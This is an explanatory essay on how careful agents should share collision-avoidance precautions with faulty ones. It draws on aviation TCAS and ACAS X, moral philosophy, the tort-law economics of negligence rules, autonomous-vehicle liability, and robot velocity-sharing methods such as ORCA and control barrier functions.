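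The Tupolev crew were obeying a controller, as pilots normally must, so they were not simply reckless. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic company had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else. This removes one reason for disobeying TCAS, which helps more than asking the other crew to guess whether it will be disobeyed.

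### How TCAS reverses an instruction

A crew should not reverse its climb or descent based on a guess, but a pair of TCAS units can change both crews' instructions together. Suppose one crew is told to climb but keeps descending, while the other descends as instructed. The units can then tell the first crew to descend and the second to climb, so the crew that disobeyed only has to continue what it was already doing.

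Engineers had added such reversals before Überlingen. Chludzinski (1999) tested them in version 7 of TCAS on about two million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, based on tracks recorded in US airspace. But reversals did not always work when needed. In 2004, engineers proposed a change to the reversal logic after European observers reported weaknesses when one aircraft does not follow its advisory. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an American research centre, helped to evaluate the change.

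The resulting version, 7.1, deals with vertical chases, in which two aircraft climb or descend together at nearly the same height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it covers cases where either aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory, or where an aircraft without TCAS happens to move in a way that defeats the other's escape. The system no longer depends on both crews obeying, but one of them still must. If the crew that has been descending as instructed ignores the reversal, the reversal does not help.

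A reversal also takes time. The unit has to observe the other aircraft long enough to tell a late response from a refusal, and the compliant crew then has to stop descending before it can climb. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses another 125 feet if its crew takes five seconds to react.

People sometimes disobey instructions because they misunderstand them. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster, when they should have slowed their climb or descent. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off". Clearer instructions make such errors less likely, so the other agent has less to make up for.

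### How ACAS X allows for pilots who do not respond

The Federal Aviation Administration has since developed a successor to TCAS called ACAS X. TCAS largely follows rules written by engineers. For ACAS X, engineers instead built a mathematical model of how encounters develop and had a computer work out in advance the best instruction for each situation.

The model describes a situation by the difference in height, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time left and the current instruction. It assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert or a reversal. The computer works backwards second by second from the moment when the aircraft would be closest, calculating the expected penalty for every possible instruction. During the flight, ACAS X looks up the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

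The model represents people's behaviour as probabilities. A pilot may respond after a few seconds, or later, and the other aircraft may change its vertical speed at random instead of following a plan. The model therefore already allows for an aircraft that ignores its instruction. ACAS X updates its measurements every second. If the other aircraft keeps descending, the predicted probability of a collision rises, and at some point a reversal becomes the best choice.

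As a simplified example, suppose the Boeing and the Tupolev are both descending, the Tupolev against its instruction, and the Boeing crew must act without coordination. The Tupolev will keep descending with probability $p$ and climb with probability $1-p$. The planes collide if both descend or both climb, so the probability of a collision is $p$ if the Boeing keeps descending and $1-p$ if it climbs. Climbing is safer only if $p$ is more than one half.

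Coordination improves these odds because the Tupolev crew's instruction also changes, so it no longer encourages them to climb into the Boeing's path. But the choice still depends on the estimate of $p$. Reversals come too late if the designers assume that pilots almost always comply, but if they assume that pilots often don't, compliant crews receive unnecessary reversals and may come to trust the system less.

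### Is it fair to expect more of the careful agent?

So far the question has been whether a careful agent *can* make up for a faulty one. Philosophers have argued about whether people have a duty to make up for others who don't do their share, mostly in discussions of poverty and aid. For example, if ten people should each give £100 for a village's medicine and five give nothing, must the other five give £200 each?

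Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people need not make up for others who fail to do their share. He regards helping others as a shared project, so each person's duty is limited to what they would have to sacrifice if everyone took part. If each person's share is £100, he thinks it would be unfair to make those who have paid it also pay for those who refused.

Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), and Zofia Stemplowska, in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016), disagree. They defend a duty to "take up the slack" by doing some of what others have failed to do. The unfairness among the donors does not settle what they owe the villagers. If nobody takes up the slack, the villagers bear the burden, and they are even less to blame for it than the donors who paid. The duty does not require ruinous sacrifices, and people who do more than their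 share still have a complaint against those who made it necessary.

The usual test case is two children drowning in a pond with two adults nearby. One adult walks away, and the second saves one child and could easily save the other. Almost everyone thinks the second adult must go back in, which is a problem for Murphy's view. His view is more appealing if the demands never end, for instance if the same adult has to rescue children every day because everyone else in town refuses.

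This argument may not fully carry over to shared roads and skies, because Murphy limits duties to help people but does not apply the same limit to duties not to harm them. A driver who fails to brake for a careless pedestrian does more than withhold help, because the driver's own car hits the pedestrian. Even someone who accepts Murphy's view can therefore hold that the driver must brake. His limit would matter more if the careful agent were not part of the danger. For example, it might excuse the driver of a parked lorry from moving into the road to stop a runaway car.

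The other difference is that many of the people at risk have no part in the decision. The Tupolev's 60 passengers did not choose its course. If two delivery robots share a pavement with pedestrians and one goes too fast, the pedestrians bear the harm whichever robot is at fault. If the other robot could have prevented an injury by stopping, it seems a poor excuse that stopping again would have been unfair to its owner.

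These considerations favour a duty to make up for a faulty agent when doing so works and requires little sacrifice. An emergency stop usually delays the careful agent by a few seconds, and it might save someone from losing a leg. But three conditions on this duty seem reasonable.

The extra care has to reduce the danger. Suppose two warehouse robots should each expose a worker to a risk of one in a million per shift, but one robot's brakes wear until its risk is five in a million. The total is now six in a million instead of two. Even if the careful robot stops altogether, the total falls only to five. The careful robot should instead alert the worker or have the faulty robot switched off, which would do far more good.

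The extra care should not shift the danger to someone else. A bus driver who brakes hard for a reckless cyclist may throw standing passengers to the floor. The driver then makes up for the cyclist's fault by endangering passengers who, like the driver, did nothing wrong. Braking hard may still be right if the cyclist would otherwise die, but the risk to passengers is a reason to brake early and gently whenever there is a sign of trouble.

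Finally, a duty to respond to a particular failure is easier to justify than a duty to always act as if everyone else were about to fail. A driver in the narrow lane who assumes that every oncoming car needs the full 30 m can never move, and careless drivers could exploit even a milder version of that duty.

The law does not demand unlimited foresight, even when a mistake harms other people. *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz*, a chapter of a German criminal-law textbook, describes a fire in which seven residents died after someone deliberately lit renovation waste piled on a staircase. A court in Stuttgart refused to try the person accused of causing the deaths by negligence, reasoning that people may generally trust others to obey the law. Many people would still have wanted the stairs cleared, because the waste could also have caught fire by accident. Trusting others to obey the law is no reason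 to ignore that risk, even though it is a reason not to guard against arson.

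## How should the burden of precaution be divided?

Economists ask which division of precaution minimizes the total cost of precautions and the accidents that still happen, which is a separate question from whether it is fair to ask more of a careful agent. *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) presented the first formal model of this kind. It covers *bilateral precaution*, where the care taken by each of two parties affects the risk of an accident.

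Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, describes the goal as making this sum as small as possible:

$$x + y + p(x, y)\,h$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are what the two parties spend on care, $p(x, y)$ is the probability of an accident, which falls as either spends more, and $h$ is the harm an accident causes. The last term, probability times harm, is the *expected harm*.

### Two cars at a blind junction

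Suppose slowing down costs each of two cars 5 cents' worth of time. If neither slows down, they have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that does $20,000 of damage, so the expected harm is 20 cents. It falls to 12 cents if one car slows down and to 6 cents if both do. With the lost time included, the total is 20 cents if neither slows down, 17 if one does and 16 if both do, so both should slow down.

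A car that slows down prevents 6 cents of harm when its partner is careful and 8 cents when its partner is careless, because a careless partner leaves more danger to remove. In this example, an agent's care is more valuable when its partner is careless.

That result depends on the expected harm when only one car slows down. If it is still 19 cents, both cars must slow down to be safe, and a car that slows down alone spends 5 cents to prevent 1 cent of harm. If one careful car is enough to reduce the harm to 6 cents, slowing down the other car prevents no further harm.

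| Expected harm if neither, one or both take care | Total cost if neither, one or both take care | Harm prevented beside a careless partner | Harm prevented beside a careful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 6 | 20, 17, 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 20, 19, 6 | 20, 24, 16 | 1 | 13 |
| 20, 6, 6 | 20, 11, 16 | 14 | 0 |

If fog doubles all the harms and slowing down still costs 5 cents, the totals in the first row become 40, 29 and 22. Slowing down then prevents 16 cents of harm beside a careless partner and 12 beside a careful one, so the case for it is much stronger than without fog. In the second row, slowing down beside a careless partner prevents only 2 cents of harm, and it wouldn't be worth it unless the fog multiplied the harms by more than five. In the third row, the total is still lowest when only one car slows down, however bad the fog gets.

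Better conditions also change the answer. If the harms in the first row are half as large, the totals with neither, one and both cars slowing down are 10, 11 and 13, so neither should slow down. At three-quarters of the original harms, the totals are 15, 14 and 14.5, so exactly one should. As conditions get worse, the arrangement with the lowest total changes from no precaution to precaution by one car and then by both. Similarly, under the COLREGs, one of two crossing ships gives way in clear weather, but both act in fog.

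Doubling every figure assumes that fog makes all three outcomes worse by the same factor. Fog may instead change how much one agent can achieve alone. In clear weather, a careful ship can often steer around a careless one, as in the third row. In fog, its crew may detect the other ship too late to do that, which moves the situation closer to the second row. Bad visibility can therefore make it more important that both ships take care, while making each less able to compensate if the other doesn't.

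The two shares need not be equal. If one vehicle is a loaded lorry that loses 7 cents by slowing down, the total in the first row is 17 cents when only the car slows down and 18 cents when both do. The lorry should then keep its speed, as long as the car can be relied on to slow down.

### Who takes care if nobody makes them?

So far the example has added up everyone's costs. Suppose instead that each car's owner bears half of the harm and ignores the other half. In the first row, slowing down then saves an owner 4 cents beside a careless car and 3 beside a careful one. Both savings are less than the 5 cents that slowing down costs, so neither car slows down. Each owner loses 10 cents per trip, but would lose only 8 if both cars slowed down.

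Thick fog removes this problem. It doubles the harms, so slowing down saves a car's owner 8 or 6 cents, and both cars do it for their own protection. A rule is most useful in moderately bad conditions, when the danger is large enough to justify precautions by both cars but too small to make them worthwhile for either owner.

The other two rows are close to extremes that Hirshleifer (1983) described in *From weakest-link to best-shot* for goods that a whole group shares. In a *weakest-link* case, the group gets only as much safety as its least careful member provides, while in a *best-shot* case it gets as much as its most careful member provides. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with a city's defences. A single wall protects the city only as well as the wall's lowest point does, but if there are several walls, only the highest matters. Varian adds a third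 case, *total effort*, in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's work.

In a best-shot case, one agent does the work and the others *free ride*, meaning they benefit without contributing. In the third row, slowing down saves an owner 7 cents if the other car is careless and nothing if it is careful. Each owner prefers the other to slow down, and if both count on that, neither will slow down.

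Adding a second safeguard can make a system less safe. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows this for organisations that assign two people to a task either could do alone. For example, a software agent checking code alone might catch 95% of errors. If two agents share the job and each checks less thoroughly because of the other, each might catch only 70%. Together they would catch only 91%, even if their misses were independent.

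Free riding can be just as extreme when safety depends on the agents' total effort. In Varian's model, the agent who gains most from safety relative to the cost of its effort then does all the work. A company with a lot to lose may therefore do all the checking even though another could do it more cheaply.

Weakest-link cases discourage free riding because nobody can rely on someone else's care to make up for their own carelessness. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which players moved one after another. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games.

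In a weakest-link case, slowing down is worthwhile only if an owner can trust the other car to be careful. In the second row, it saves an owner 6.5 cents beside a careful car but only half a cent beside a careless one. Both owners therefore slow down if they expect care from each other, and neither does if they expect carelessness. Each outcome is stable because neither owner can gain by changing alone. Even in fog, it's possible that neither will slow down, because with harms doubled, slowing down beside a careless car still saves only 1 cent, too little to make it worthwhile.

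In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that, for a wide range of costs and risks, either every firm invests in security or none does. Their first example is airlines. An airline gains less from screening its own bags if it also loads unscreened bags from other airlines. In some cases, the incentive to invest shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

In Varian's model, the number of agents also affects reliability. If some agents find it harder to take care than others, adding more agents makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include one that can take care easily. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the agent that finds care hardest sets the level for everyone. For example, if 50 software agents have permission to delete a folder, its safety depends on the least careful one.

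The outcome also depends on whether agents can observe one another's precautions before choosing their own. This helps in a weakest-link case, because a car that visibly slows down gives the other a reason to slow down as well. Varian finds that the agents then reach the best of the possible outcomes. In a total-effort case, however, an agent that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to the next. Varian finds that taking turns never makes such a system more reliable and sometimes makes it less so.

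### What liability rules lead the two parties to do

A law that makes people pay for harm can give them a reason to take care when they would otherwise have none. The best-known formula for this comes from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, described in Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (1998). A tug's crew in New York Harbor badly adjusted a barge's mooring lines, and the barge broke away, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The barge's owner had left nobody on board that day.

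Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident times the resulting loss. Keeping an attendant on the barge would have cost less than that and could have prevented the sinking. The barge's owner was therefore negligent too, even though the tug's crew had made the first mistake.

Liability rules differ in who pays when one or both parties have been careless. We can compare them using the first row of the table again, this time with a driver and a cyclist as the parties and all the harm falling on the cyclist. The third column of the next table shows what each party does if both respond to the rule. The last two columns show what one party does if the other is careless regardless of the rule, for example because of a faulty sensor or a lapse of attention.

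| Rule | Who bears the harm | Who takes care | Driver, beside a careless cyclist | Cyclist, beside a careless driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | The cyclist | Cyclist only | No care | Care |
| Strict liability | The driver | Driver only | Care | No care |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | The driver, unless the cyclist was careless | Both | No care | Care |
| Negligence | The driver if careless, otherwise the cyclist | Both | Care | No care |
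| Negligence with contributory negligence | The driver if careless and the cyclist was careful, otherwise the cyclist | Both | No care | Care |
| Comparative negligence | Both share it if both were careless; if only one was, that one; if neither was, the cyclist | Both | Care | Care |

Without liability, the driver has no financial reason to slow down, and under strict liability the cyclist has none, because the driver will pay for everything. The total is 17 cents under either of these rules and 16 cents under the other four rules.

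Under a negligence rule, for example, a careful driver pays 5 cents for slowing down and nothing for accidents, but a careless one pays for the harm, which is 12 cents even if the cyclist is careful. So the driver slows down. The cyclist then bears the remaining harm and takes care too, because 5 cents of care plus 6 cents of harm is less than the 12 cents of harm without it.

The difference between comparative negligence and the other negligence rules matters when a party doesn't respond to incentives, as with an agent whose sensor is broken. Shavell treats the difference as moot because, if courts set the right standards and everyone responds to them, the two parties are never both careless. Under plain negligence, a cyclist beside a careless driver receives full compensation and has no financial reason to take care, although that care would prevent 8 cents of harm. Under contributory negligence,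 a driver beside a careless cyclist is not liable at all. Comparative negligence gives both a reason to take care whatever the other does, as long as each pays a large enough share when both are careless. With an equal split, a careless party would pay 10 cents and a careful one only 5.

People take care to avoid pain, guilt and prison as well as financial loss, so a cyclist who expects compensation will still brake for a speeding car. Programs lack these other motives unless their designers build in something equivalent, so financial incentives may matter more for automated agents.

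Comparative negligence can also lead to wasteful care. In the second row of the first table, a cyclist beside a careless driver would still spend 5 cents to prevent only 1 cent of harm, because doing so avoids a share of the liability. A court could prevent this by asking what a reasonable person would have done beside *that* driver, but it would then need to know what the cyclist could observe at the time. Every rule that leads both parties to take care requires the court to work out the right level of care for at least one of them. In fog, the court would have to estimate how far someone could see on a particular night months earlier.

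When one party's care is enough, Hand's formula, even correctly applied, can put the burden on the wrong party. In an example from Feldman and Frost, an accident has an expected cost of 100 dollars, and either the defendant can prevent it for 30 dollars or the victim can for 25. Since 30 is less than 100, the defendant would be negligent not to take the precaution, so the defendant pays for it. The victim, knowing this, does nothing, and the precaution costs 5 dollars more than necessary. Feldman and Frost discuss a correction that makes the defendant liable only if the defendant's precaution is the cheaper one.

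A court in Illinois tried something similar in 1858, letting a slightly negligent victim recover from a grossly negligent railway. Illinois had given up the rule by the 1890s, partly because juries had no clear definition of "gross". A warehouse owner could apply the idea more easily, because the owner can measure in advance which robot loses the least time by stopping.

### Accidents between two automated cars

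A driver who hits a cyclist is usually unhurt, but when two cars collide, both are damaged. Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that this difference changes the effect of liability. The model assumes that all cars drive themselves, so people choose only how safe a car to buy and how many miles to travel in it.

Suppose cars A and B collide and each owner loses $25,000. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so the payments cancel out. Each owner is still $25,000 worse off, just as they would be with no liability, although the accident cost $50,000 in total.

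Making manufacturers strictly liable doesn't help in this model. A manufacturer that has to pay for the harm its cars cause recovers the money from its customers, who are compensated for their own losses, so an accident again costs each customer 25,000 dollars. Shavell argues that customers would demand cars safe enough to protect themselves against a loss of that size even without liability, so liability doesn't increase the demand for safer cars.

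For example, suppose A and B meet 50 times a year, with a 0.3% chance of an accident each time, and a 1,000-dollar safety feature on A would lower the chance to 0.25%. The feature prevents 0.025 accidents a year, which is worth 1,250 dollars to the two owners together but only 625 to A's owner. A's owner will not buy it. (Shavell chose unrealistically high accident rates to keep the arithmetic simple.)

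Shavell's solution is to have both sides pay damages to the state instead of to each other. A's owner would then bear a loss of 25,000 dollars and pay another 25,000 for the harm to B. Since the accident would cost A's owner the full 50,000, the safety feature is worth buying.

A negligence rule for manufacturers would also make them sell cars that are safe enough, but Shavell sees two weaknesses in it. First, a court would have to decide how good every part of the car should be, including whether its sensors ought to detect black ice. Second, once a car meets the standard, its owner pays nothing for the harm it still does to others. In the example, another 1,000 miles of travel in car A with the safety feature adds $625 of expected harm, but the owner bears only $312.50 of it and may therefore travel too much. Negligence law mostly ignores precautions such as staying at home in fog.

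Payment to the state also works well when one partner is faulty. Each owner pays for the full harm, so each has a reason to take care exactly when the harm prevented outweighs the burden of taking care, given what the other does. In the table for the blind junction, a car with a careless partner slows down in the first row but not in the second, where the effort would be wasted.

But the rule does not solve the trust problem in a weakest-link case. If each owner expects the other to be careless, slowing down still costs 5 cents and prevents only 1 cent of loss, so neither slows down. Varian concludes that strict liability is inadequate in such cases and that a negligence standard works better, partly because it lets everyone expect the same level of care from everyone else.

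Another objection is that two owners whose cars collide could save a combined 50,000 dollars by not reporting the accident. Shavell replies that automated cars will record their accidents electronically and that the state can demand the records. Victims would receive no damages, so they would have to rely on their own insurance.

The rule could also make some cars too cautious. Shavell notes that it works only if the two sides choose separately, because together they pay 100,000 dollars for an accident that costs 50,000. If two driverless taxis from the same fleet collide, one company pays the full 100,000 dollars. That company already bears the damage to both cars, so it would have the right incentive without any liability. A state that adopted the rule would need an exception for such collisions.

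### When nobody knows where the danger starts

All these calculations assume that the agents know the figures. Sometimes they know that too little precaution will cause a disaster but not how much is too little.

Suppose ten software agents share a server that will crash unless enough of them reduce their load. Reducing its load lowers an agent's payoff by 5, and a crash lowers every agent's payoff by 20. If everyone knows that all ten reductions are needed, an agent that expects the other nine to reduce their load will do so too, because its own reduction prevents a crash.

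Now suppose the number of reductions needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each reduction then lowers the chance of a crash by only ten percentage points. That is worth 20 to the group but only 2 to the agent that makes the reduction, which is less than the 5 it gives up. Each agent does better by leaving the reductions to others, and if they all do, the server crashes for certain.

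Uncertainty about how bad a crash would be does not have this effect. If each agent would lose either 10 or 30, with equal probability, the average loss is still 20 and the tenth agent still has good reason to join in.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning with a laboratory game. They report that when players knew where the dangerous threshold lay, fear of crossing it made collective action to avoid it almost certain. Cooperation survived uncertainty about how much damage crossing the threshold would do, but collapsed when its location was uncertain.

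Whether cooperation holds also depends on the amount of uncertainty. In the server example, if the number needed is eight, nine or ten, the last agent's reduction has a one-in-three chance of being decisive and is worth about 6.7, so cooperation can hold. If the number could be anything from six to ten, the chance is one in five, so the reduction is worth only 4 and cooperation fails. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and found that players' behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it.

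A related experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that every group succeeded when the threshold was known. Groups did particularly badly when they didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was. It helped when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden equally.

Bad visibility can create either kind of uncertainty. A driver who doesn't know whether a crash would cause a dent or a death has good reason to slow down. But if ten ships each have to leave some room in a foggy channel, and nobody knows how much room is enough in total, each crew may see little use in its own contribution. The experiments involved people playing for money, so they are only weak evidence about ships or programs, but they suggest that telling agents to be careful because the limit is unknown may not be enough. With a fixed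 requirement, such as a speed or a distance, each agent knows what it must do, but someone has to enforce the requirement because the danger alone no longer provides the incentive.

### Do careful machines invite others to take advantage?

If a car always stops for people in the road, people have less reason to stay out of its way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that this could become a serious problem for automated cars. As The Register's *Programmed for safety, automated vehicles promise slow going* (2016) summarises the reasoning, pedestrians and drivers play a game of chicken, in which each would like the other to give way. Pedestrians usually wait because a human driver might hit them, but they know, or will soon discover, that an automated car will defer to them.

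According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, his model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. Automated cars would then be slow in cities, which could make the cars less popular. Millard-Ball also sees a possible benefit, since the cars might encourage neighbourhoods designed more for walking.

Millard-Ball's conclusion comes from a model, which can't show how many people would step out in front of a moving car. Convincing field evidence would have to compare how similar pedestrians behave in front of automated and human-driven cars on the same streets. Pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated to take advantage of their caution. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that while both kinds share the road, people who can't tell them apart may still wait. That confusion protects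 automated cars only temporarily, and it doesn't protect driverless taxis with conspicuous sensors on the roof.

It can be efficient for people to relax when machines are careful. Suppose the expected harm is 20 cents if neither a car nor a pedestrian takes care, 4 cents if only the car does, and 1 cent if both do. With care again costing 5 cents each, the cheapest arrangement is for only the car to take care. This may reasonably describe a quiet street with good automated cars.

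However, the calculation leaves out the delay to other people. A pedestrian who steps out to save ten seconds might delay three passengers by eight seconds each, and the people in the cars behind them by more. The calculation also depends on the car detecting the pedestrian. Someone who has learned on clear days that cars always stop may step out in fog, when both need to take care because the car detects people later and needs more room.

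Making the cars less predictable would restore some of pedestrians' old fear of stepping out, but only if the cars might actually hit people, which no manufacturer could defend. Liability rules don't help much either. If the car stops in time, nobody needs compensation for an injury, and the pedestrian owes nothing for the delay. A city could put up barriers or fine people who step out, but it would have to decide whether faster taxis are worth making streets less pleasant to walk in.

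Regulators can deal with other cars more easily than with pedestrians. A manufacturer could program its cars to push into any gap because it knows that a rival's cars will brake. But its software applies the same policy at thousands of junctions, so a regulator can test for that policy and forbid it before anyone crashes. A rule could also count how often a manufacturer's cars force others to brake, and penalise the manufacturer for imposing those precautions.

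## How do robots share the work of avoiding each other?

Two robots that meet in a warehouse may have less than a second to settle how much each will do to avoid a collision, and they often can't exchange messages. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) proposed a rule that needs no messages. Each robot makes half of the change in velocity that would avoid the collision and relies on the other robot to do the rest.

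### Half the change each

Each robot measures the other's position, velocity and shape. It uses these to calculate the *velocity obstacle*, the set of its own velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its current velocity. If its own current velocity is in that set, at least one of the robots has to change course or speed.

Whether two robots are on course to collide depends on their relative velocity (the motion of one as seen from the other), so a change in either robot's velocity can help. Each robot's program finds the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids the collision. The robots each make half of that change, in opposite directions.

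Suppose two round robots, each 1 m wide, drive straight at each other, each at 2 m/s. Their centres are 4 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. The smallest change in relative velocity that achieves this is one quarter of the 4 m/s closing speed, or 1 m/s. The robots split this equally, so each changes its own velocity by 0.5 m/s, almost all of it sideways. This leaves no gap between them as they pass, so in practice designers add a margin.

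Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots following this rule will not collide or keep swerving back and forth. The robots also pass on matching sides, because if the smallest change takes one to its left, it does the same for the other. TCAS units exchange messages to coordinate aircraft in a similar way. When two robots meet exactly head-on, left and right are equally good, so designers need a convention, such as ships turning to starboard.

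The proof assumes that both robots follow the rule, measure each other exactly and can adopt the new velocity immediately. With more than two robots, each needs a velocity that avoids collisions with all the others, which may not exist in a dense crowd. A 2011 version of the method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), turns each half-change into a simple limit on the robot's velocity. A computer can then quickly find the permitted velocity closest to the one the robot would otherwise choose.

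The shares don't have to be equal. A heavily loaded robot could make 20% of the change and an empty one 80%, and the proof still holds as long as the shares add up to 100%. But both programs must use the same split. If each robot is set to make 20% of the change and leave the rest to the other, together they make only 40% of it.

### What if one robot does nothing?

Suppose one robot is faulty and drives straight on. The other makes only its half of the change, so the total change is 0.5 m/s too small. If nothing else changed, their centres would come within about 0.5 m of each other, and the robots would collide.

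The careful robot can recover some of this by recalculating. Each time it detects that the two are still on a collision course, it makes half of the remaining change. If it recalculates ten times a second and can change its velocity instantly, it gets within about a centimetre of the clearance it needs. A heavy robot that turns slowly may not complete the change in time.

Each robot could instead make the whole change itself. Earlier methods did this because they treated other robots as obstacles that don't react. This works well when the other robot is faulty. When both robots work properly, they change their relative velocity by 2 m/s instead of 1 and would pass almost 2 m apart, which wastes space in a narrow aisle.

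They may not even hold that course. Once both have turned, each robot's program calculates that its old, direct velocity is safe again, because the other robot's turn alone is enough to avoid a collision. Both turn back onto a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

A share between half and the whole is a compromise. The table shows the total change after each of three calculations, assuming the two robots need a change of 1 m/s throughout and return towards their direct courses whenever the rule allows.

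| Share each robot is set to make | Both robots work | The other robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1, 1, 1 m/s | 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 m/s |
| 70% | 1.4, 0.84, 1.06 m/s | 0.7, 0.91, 0.97 m/s |
| 100% | 2, 0, 2 m/s | 1, 1, 1 m/s |

When each robot takes a 70% share of the avoidance, two working robots first turn too far and then not quite far enough, but the wobble soon dies out. If one robot is faulty, the other gets close to the full change much sooner than it would with a 50% share. Some extra caution therefore does fairly little harm here, but full caution by both robots makes their motion unstable.

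### How much room does an uncertain position need?

Robots never measure positions exactly, so they need extra room. *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) models each robot's position as a bell curve around the best estimate and limits the probability of a collision.

Suppose the estimate of each robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm along the line between them, and the errors are independent. The estimated distance between them then has a standard deviation of about 14 cm. To keep the probability of an overlap to 1%, the robots' estimated centres must be 2.33 of these standard deviations further apart than the usual 1 m, or about 1.33 m. If fog doubles both robots' standard deviations, the centres must be about 1.66 m apart.

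Designers can instead enlarge each robot's radius in the calculation. Covering each robot's own error to the same standard adds 23 cm to each radius, so the centres must stay about 1.47 m apart. This is more than necessary, because it allows for both errors being large and in the dangerous direction at once. *Chance constraint based multi agent navigation under uncertainty* (2016), which compares the two approaches, also indicates that robots may have to slow down more with enlarged radii.

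The extra room increases the change in velocity that the robots have to share. In the head-on example, a clearance of 1.33 m requires a change of 1.33 m/s, or about 0.67 m/s from each robot. If only one robot's program allows for the errors, and that robot makes only half of the change, the other still contributes 0.5 m/s and the total is about 0.17 m/s short. The robot that allows for the errors therefore has to make more than half of the change to get the full margin.

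A bell curve suits small measurement errors, but not a robot that the sensors have missed altogether.

### Writing the shares into a safety constraint

Another method uses a *control barrier function*, a measure of safety that must not fall too quickly. For two robots, the measure $h$ could be the gap between them minus the smallest gap allowed. The constraint is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the designers.

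Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. With 4 m to spare, the gap may shrink at up to 2 m/s, and with 1 m to spare, at only 0.5 m/s. With nothing to spare, it may not shrink at all. Robots that start in a safe state therefore stay in one if they obey the constraint. A safety filter replaces any planned action that would break the constraint with the closest action that satisfies it.

The constraint limits the speed at which the two robots approach each other, but it doesn't determine how much each must slow down. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, split it evenly and then add a responsibility term for each agent. If robot $i$ controls its approach speed $v_i$ directly, its part of the constraint is

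$$v_i \le \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha h - \gamma_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ is its responsibility term. With 4 m to spare and both terms at zero, each robot may approach at 1 m/s. With terms of 0.3 and −0.3, the first may approach at 0.7 m/s and the second at 1.3 m/s. The terms must add up to at least zero, so one robot may do less only if the other does enough to make up for it.

An even split still fails if one robot is faulty. Suppose the second robot approaches at 1.5 m/s whatever happens. The first slows down as the gap closes, but its speed limit reaches zero only when no spare distance is left, and the faulty robot keeps moving toward it after it stops.

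A worst-case constraint prevents this by assuming that the other robot will do the most dangerous thing it can. If the other robot can drive at 2.5 m/s, the first must reverse at 0.5 m/s even with 4 m to spare, and even if the other isn't moving.

### Learning the shares from human drivers

Cosner and colleagues sought a constraint between these two by learning the shares from recordings of traffic in Boston. Their neural network takes an image of the road layout and the motion of two cars, and calculates a responsibility term. It learned to give a car behind more responsibility than the one in front, and to make a car stopped at a junction responsible for not interfering with a car already crossing.

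They then tested the learned shares in 120 ten-second simulated scenarios. They made the car's planner accelerate too much so that the safety filter had something to correct.

| Measure | Worst-case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |
| Violations of the constraint in recorded human driving | 44% | 8% | 10% |

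The learned shares did as well on safety as the worst-case constraint, with almost no loss of distance compared with an even split. But if the safety percentages count scenarios, the difference is one violation versus three, which could easily be chance. The last row is better evidence that the worst-case constraint poorly describes how people drive.

Learning each driver's share of the work from recordings is difficult because a recording doesn't show why a driver slowed down. The driver may have been making room for another car or looking for a parking space. Cosner and colleagues therefore favour the most demanding responsibility terms that still fit the recorded driving, which is reasonable, though other choices are possible.

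*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) instead defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it would otherwise do. Each agent has a weight, and the weights add up to one. An optimisation program multiplies the square of each agent's departure by its weight and minimises the total, so a lower weight means more responsibility. If two robots with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 need a combined change of 1 m/s, the first contributes 0.2 m/s and the second 0.8 m/s, ignoring small technical terms.

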